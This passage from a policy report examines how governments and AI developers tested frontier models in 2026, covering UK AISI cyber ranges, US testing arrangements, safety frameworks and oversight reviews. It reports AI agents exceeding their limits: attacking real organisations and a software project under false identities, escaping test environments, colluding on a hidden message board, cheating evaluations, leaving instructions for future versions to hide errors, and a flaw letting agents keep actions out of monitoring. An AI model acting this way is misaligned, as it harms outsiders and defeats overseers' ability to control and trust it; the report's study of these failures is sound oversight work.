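The US government has used stronger measures outside this framework. The Congressional Research Service refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So a developer that joins a voluntary testing scheme cannot assume that every later request will also be voluntary. The risk of compulsion might encourage companies to cooperate early or make them reluctant to show the government what their models can do. Clear rules on how officials may use test results would help, as would a right of appeal,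 which Carvao counts among the safeguards any pre-release review needs.

EU law sets out more definite consequences. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, and it can fine developers that do not comply. A recall works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If the weights have been published, a recall can stop further official distribution, but existing copies remain.

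A purchasing body can decline to buy a model that it judges does not meet its requirements. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous to the public, so declining is a suitable response to reliability and security problems that matter to one agency but would not justify a ban. The effect on the wider market depends on how much the developer values government contracts.

Governments could also act through cloud providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might refuse to host a model that lacks a required licence or breaks the rules. There are few large providers, so a regulator would deal with only a few companies. A developer with its own data centres would escape unless the rules also covered internal computing, which Heim and colleagues recommend. Developers could also move their work abroad, so several countries would need to adopt similar rules.

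## What government evaluations have found, and where they have failed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more about its tests than its American counterpart does, so most of the public evidence about government evaluation comes from Britain. AISI's best-documented work is on hacking, where it has run the same tests on competing developers' models and shown how quickly the models are improving. In July 2026, however, agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people. The American centre stopped publishing its assessments, lost two directors within months and has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

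### What the UK tests have found

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, after two years of testing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. AISI's testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

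AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack, which short tasks do not show. These ranges are simulated networks where an agent has to find its own way through many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

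With ten attempts each, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, but much stronger evidence that a model could sometimes complete the whole attack without human help.

AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and its machines have automated protection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an agent starts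 with a network connection but no login credentials and has to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy every time they completed a run. Mathur reports the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security reports the times and costs.

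| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked the latest security patches. A mistake in the router settings let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results.

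In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence body, warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The result still matters because, for a few hundred dollars, a model without safeguards could take over a fairly well-protected network that nobody was actively defending.

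Zero Energy also shows how quickly a government test can lose its ability to distinguish between the most capable models. The two newest models solve the range every time, so evaluators can still use it to compare their speed and cost, but not their ability to complete the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure gave little warning of this. Recording how far each failed run got would give an overseer earlier notice than counting only full successes, because models are close to solving a test when their failed runs start to end near the finish.

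The router mistake was a separate fault in the test itself. It would have shown up as an agent reaching a protected system without first completing the stage meant to lead there. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability in a closed model appears in open-weight ones. A developer that tests only its own models cannot make this comparison.

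### What a state can add

Private companies can build cyber ranges, and SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI with Zero Energy. A state's particular advantage is its knowledge of attackers. The NCSC, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review Zero Energy's security design. Officials with clearances can base a test on attacks they have seen but cannot discuss publicly. It is hard to tell how much this has improved the results, because AISI's published findings do not separate the contribution of classified knowledge from what any skilled team could have done.

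A state can also act on a finding quickly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy reached the Prime Minister before publication. The NCSC used them to warn organisations that their cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and to advise them to disconnect systems that do not need the internet. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* similarly describes AISI sharing findings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. A private tester could publish the same result, but few organisations would treat it as an official warning.

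The warning still came late for the public, because AISI published it two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. That may be a good reason to allow the release, but customers had to make decisions for two weeks without the government's finding. An overseer can track this problem by comparing the dates when evaluators reach a serious result, the model is released and the public learns of the result.

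In the United States, the government chose the subject of one test and a contractor built it. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems, and the American centre, CAISSI. The two began working together in February 2025 under a cooperative research agreement. Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

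DualChem's questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's researchers did not find that models refused more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, though they had expected this.

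These results are useful for finding weak safeguards, but they do not show how much a model would help a beginner make something. Scale may also have a conflict of interest, because it sells testing to private companies as well as to governments. The division of work limits the effect of any conflict, because the government chose the subject and, in Scale's view, has to make the policy decisions itself.

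Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training. But if it tested closed models through the developers' interfaces, as outside evaluators usually do, the developers could have recorded the questions. If the questions leaked, scores would probably rise quickly on them but much less on new questions of the same difficulty. The centre could check for a leak by holding back some questions and using them only once.

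### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which compared an older cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's investigation found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

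Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The five other models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events.

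In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions, though it acknowledges that several came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being careful.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. The access let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common in evaluations of this kind and helped measure a model's full ability. But AISI had first accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because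 it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

A faulty prompt also made some agents believe they could not solve the task within its limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, since other agents exceeded those limits even when they had everything they needed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes later reviews by AISI and Anthropic, which found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on. In replays from one point in the original run, it also attempted the attack far more often than three other models. Both the design of the test and the model's own tendencies therefore contributed.

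AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. General network monitoring picked it up, as AISI had no system for watching what the agents did during the evaluation. Because detection was slow, faster containment would have made little difference to most of what the agents did.

There had been earlier signs. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Both findings showed that agents were exploring beyond what their testers intended, though neither meant that an agent would attack strangers. An overseer could have asked when AISI had last reviewed the agents' internet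 access, and whether any agents were contacting sites their tasks did not require.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it had made them with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations:

- Testers now have tighter controls on agents' internet access. AISI had said in its incident report that someone would have to justify such access each time.
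- Staff monitor evaluations in real time. The aim is to flag or block actions outside the task as they happen.
- AISI has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Its plans included checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

AISI calls this the first phase of the work. For the Zero Energy runs, it switched off internet access completely. As a result, the router mistake in those runs was much less dangerous, since it gave agents a shortcut inside a simulation but no way to reach real systems. The mistake also shows that configuration errors will continue, so an evaluator needs more than one barrier between an agent and the outside world.

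AISI also looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, where an attack could not reach anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the September results. The tests measured how often a model carried out supply chain attacks on targets outside its task, by tampering with software that other people would later install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. For a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without its hacking filters, the figure was 29.2%.

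AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were part of the task. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

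The main weakness of these figures is that a model may behave differently when it notices that it is in a simulation. It might take more risks because nothing seems real, or fewer because it expects someone to be watching. The July incident makes it harder to dismiss the results as an effect of the simulation, although it mostly involved a different model. AISI considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It also notes that tests based on past incidents cannot find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

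Developers' own tests led to similar incidents in 2026, so the July runs do not prove that governments are worse at containing models. AISI disclosed its failure in August, notified affected people, and said it would arrange an outside review by METR, a non-profit testing organisation. However, most of the public account comes from AISI itself and from Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions.

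### Who checks a secret standard

Executive Order 14409 makes the American test of hacking ability classified. Some of this secrecy is justified because it protects the questions and any secret software flaws behind them, and stops developers from aiming to score just below the threshold. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues add in *Public vs Private Bodies* that the results of a search for weaknesses can show people how to misuse a model.

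These arguments are more convincing as reasons to hide the questions, the threshold and the detailed results than as reasons to hide who makes a decision, how long it takes or how a developer can challenge it. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the finished framework for voluntary testing as of 10 September. Companies that helped write the framework may know its rules, but customers and smaller developers cannot judge them. An unclassified summary would reveal very little to an attacker. When an agency misses its own deadline without publishing even a summary, an overseer should ask which parts are really sensitive.

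The NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists article by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch an error. For example, if the benchmark misses a kind of attack, the agency that declares the model below the threshold is the same one that chose the benchmark.

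Liu proposes adding outside assessors. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do long-term research for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use.

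The order gives no public criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Liu's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria based on the function a partner performs, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Published criteria would help a company that runs a power grid, for example, find out why it did not qualify. They would also make it harder for officials to reward a favoured company.

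Liu accepts that another assessor would take more time and resources. The delay could be a problem because the government may have a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it. The assessors she proposes would also be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. They would be well placed to find technical mistakes but less able to resist pressure from their sponsor. The public would learn nothing more unless the assessors published something.

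The NSA could keep the standard unpublished and still let an auditor with a security clearance see when it set the threshold and when it first saw each model's results. There would be reason to investigate if the agency changed the threshold after seeing the results, made a series of decisions without written reasons, or used a benchmark that nobody outside the agency had repeated.

### The American centre and the White House

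In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the American testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the new order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to unnamed people. The centre continued to test models for the government. In May, White House officials had also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

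The instruction came partly from rivalry inside the administration. According to the same people, some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried that too much testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

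The halt was not complete, because AISI published a joint UK-US assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. But the temporary reason for the halt has become less convincing now that the administration has finished the framework, which it did in August. Congress began asking that month why the centre's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press (AP) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

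The centre's chain of command was changing too. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report from the news website The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

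AP reported in November that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political officials could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

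Others quoted by AP see an advantage, because a small centre close to the president could become more prominent and perhaps get more money. This is plausible, since a finding is of little use if nobody with authority reads it. AISI's results on Zero Energy also went to the head of government first, but AISI then published them, so outsiders could compare what the government knew with what it did. The American arrangement is more worrying because the reporting became more political while publication stopped.

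None of these accounts shows that an official altered a test result, and the most important claims rest on unnamed sources. Still, the halt in publication makes interference harder to detect. An inspector could keep a dated copy of each assessment when the technical staff submit it and compare it with the final version. Outsiders have less evidence, but they can notice when an agency withdraws an announcement, misses its usual publication dates or changes who its staff report to without a written order.

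### Money, staff and time

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Hindustan Times reports that some officials linked the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Other staff have also left.

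Stein and colleagues estimate how large a public audit body should be from the staffing of public bodies in the nine auditing regimes they studied, which cover industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scaled that staffing to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They conclude that the public body would need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation. One serious threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors.

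Stein and colleagues call these figures rough. Revenue is a poor measure of how many audits an industry needs, and their comparison describes other regimes but does not show that more staff make them more effective. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the figures were considerably wrong. If the American centre spent its whole budget on staff at an assumed $200,000 each, it could employ 50 people and would have nothing left for computers or secure buildings.

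A government can manage with fewer staff if it does only part of the evaluation work itself. Stein and colleagues would have a public body, or auditors it appoints, run the tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information and deep access to a model. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security, and run standard question-and-answer tests. The public body would still need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complicated medical products directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams.

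Skilled people are also the main cost of a difficult test. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used only about $2,000 of computing, while building the range took five months. Staff turnover is therefore expensive, because a new team has to learn how the range works before it can maintain it or interpret an odd result. Warning signs include vacant posts, a long series of acting directors and, less visibly, a test that only one remaining member of staff knows how to run.

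AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing, so a test that limits computing to save money can underestimate a dangerous ability. AISI has released software that makes better use of a limited budget by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough and continuing where the result is uncertain. Another of its tools helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

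The order in which governments test a model also affects efficiency. The United States has reportedly asked to test new models before the UK does. An American team might want this for security reasons, or so that its own government hears of a danger first. But if the developer keeps its release date, each day the American team has the model to itself reduces the testing time left for the UK team, which has more money and a better record of publishing its results.

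The two governments could instead test models together, as they have before. In late 2024 they jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release, and they did the same with Kimi K3 in 2026. Joint testing lets each team check the other's work and spares the developer two separate reviews, though each government may want to keep its most secret tests to itself. If AISI starts receiving models closer to their release dates, it will have to choose between shorter tests and results that arrive after the model is released.

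## Self-regulation: how developers test their own models, and with what results

Developers start testing a model long before any government sees it, and in many countries no law requires them to test it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. People in most of these countries therefore depend on tests that foreign developers chose to run.

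The study leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Some American states are adding their own rules. Starting in 2028, for example, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### From the safety framework to the release decision

Self-regulation usually starts with a safety framework, a policy in which the developer lists the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a capability threshold for each one, and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards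 before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The developer then tests the model against the thresholds, usually more than once, because training keeps changing it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such test for GPT-5. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

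If the model approaches or crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, install filters that block dangerous answers, or restrict the strongest version to customers it has checked. It then decides whether to release the model and publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, results and safeguards. The card normally appears with the model, so outsiders learn the reasons for a release after it has begun.

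Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) shows how much judgement these steps involve. The company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements can both be true, because a model can speed up a capable group's work without reaching the level of ability the threshold describes. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the model had crossed it. Readers who rely on the card therefore need the exact wording of the threshold and the worst test result, as well as the conclusion.

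System cards are also easier to understand if the reader knows what crossing a threshold triggers. Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, restricted who could use GPT-6 Astra and for what, but did not prevent its release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and two days later the company began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

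### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

A developer has all the access to its model that outside evaluators have to negotiate for, and it can use that access without sending the weights to anyone else. It gives up this security advantage if it hires a contractor and provides the same access on the contractor's machines.

Developers can also test a model while it is still in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found, during training, that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who received only the finished model might notice that it hid errors, but would have trouble finding out when it started doing so. A developer that catches such behaviour early can change the training before it becomes established.

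Some tests need more computing power and engineering skill than most outsiders have. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them itself to test whether a malicious user could bring them to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and it invited outside assessors to review the method. The assessors spent several weeks examining the results and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This was efficient because the assessors did not have to repeat an expensive experiment, but they still relied on OpenAI to have run it as described.

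Self-testing is fast because nobody has to negotiate an agreement or set up access. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first public warning about Astra's hacking ability to the first outside customers. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum of about that long for an outside evaluation alone. But this speed also helps developers that want to launch before a competitor.

Self-testing can also stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law had forced OpenAI to shelve it. The fault is serious in an agent with access to a company's computers, because a user who allows it to repair one system may find that it has altered another.

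This case offers uncertain support for self-regulation in general, because OpenAI decided to shelve the model two months after its agents had attacked another company, when California was already investigating. A developer under less pressure might have released the model with a warning. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. To judge whether the shelving solved the problem or only postponed it, a customer would need to know how the newer model did on the tests its predecessor failed.

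Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent it from causing harm while the developer tests it or uses it internally, which is when most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened.

### When the developer changes its own rule

Developers can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model, but dropped the pledge when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

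Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the pledge. Its new policy is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which lay out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

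The argument is reasonable, since Anthropic cannot make its rivals stop. But it already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. Under the new rule, the commitment is weakest when competitors are close, which is also when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Outsiders also cannot easily check the condition, because they do not know how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic believes it is.

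Anthropic has still paused some work. In August 2026, after incidents in its own tests, it halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps were much smaller than a halt to development, and Anthropic alone decided when they would begin and end.

Those who rely on a developer's framework can partly protect themselves against changes to it. A large customer can write a specific version into its contract, so that later revisions do not remove the commitment it paid for. Others can keep a dated copy and compare it with the next version. A developer that weakens a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it should have to explain why.

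### Tests that reached real organisations

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was supposed to run offline, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the agents escaped the test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not determine until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

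METR's August report on the attack found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. OpenAI's isolation failed, and its monitoring did not alert staff in time to stop the attack, which lasted more than two days.

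Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit organisation carried out the investigation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The broad account is probably sound, since OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, but the agents' motives and exact numbers are less certain.

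Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

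Some failures began with a contractor, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. It ran "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says these exercises should have been isolated from the internet, but a configuration mistake gave its models access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links misconfigurations at Irregular to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

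When several developers hire the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect them all. Each company may have had its own framework and safety team, but they depended on the same firm to build a secure test environment. A specialist can still be the better choice, since it sees more kinds of attack than any single developer does. But an insurer that covers several AI companies, for example, should ask whether they share a testing supplier.

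The UK institute's tests also reached real people that July, so having a government run the tests would not by itself have solved the problem. The evaluators had different reasons for allowing internet access, but in each case agents with strong hacking skills could reach outside systems and nobody was watching closely enough.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published new disclosure rules and promised to favour disclosure even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. Outsiders can check that promise by comparing when an incident began, when OpenAI noticed it and when the people affected heard of it.

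In October, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They apply when an AI agent undermines its operator's rules or controls without being instructed to. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

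These steps address weaknesses in the summer's tests, especially slow detection and late reporting. They also give small developers a procedure they would otherwise have to invent. But a company can ignore them without penalty, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it follows them. A customer or insurer could make them more effective by requiring a developer to show, for example, who can stop a test at night and when that person last practised doing so.

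### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI had assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. In some, agents allegedly entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information or gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems.

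OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. The count of 80 is hard to interpret without details because it could include both minor breaches and serious attacks.

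The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a state attorney general had trouble obtaining by subpoena the kind of information that companies are supposed to disclose voluntarily under self-regulation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

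The suit could make voluntary promises more binding. The law may not have required OpenAI to promise strict controls, but a company that makes such a promise and breaks it may be misleading consumers. California is seeking financial penalties and a court order requiring safer testing. If it wins, developers will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but they may also promise less or describe their tests too vaguely for anyone to prove a statement false.

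### Inviting outsiders in

Developers often respond to doubts about their own tests by inviting outsiders to examine them. Anyone relying on such a review can judge its independence by asking who pays for it, who decides what the reviewers may publish, and who can end their access.

In November 2025, OpenAI described its usual terms for assessors, who sign a confidentiality agreement and need the company's written approval before they publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. The company offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, which some decline, and payment never depends on the result. OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct mistakes, but under these terms it could also block an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model.

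METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed this pattern. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a less restricted version, the model's written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about its risks. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed material, though the disclosure does not make the report more independent.

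The next experiment gave outsiders more access to the company. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety organisation, each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions out of the monitoring system. In three weeks, two people found faults that OpenAI's own staff had missed, which is a good result for so little work.

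The exercise improved security more than transparency. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes.

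### The promises of September 2026

In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Unlike a visitor who tests only the finished model, an embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and see how staff react to a bad result.

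OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay, but it needs a fixed deadline, as does a developer's review of a government report.

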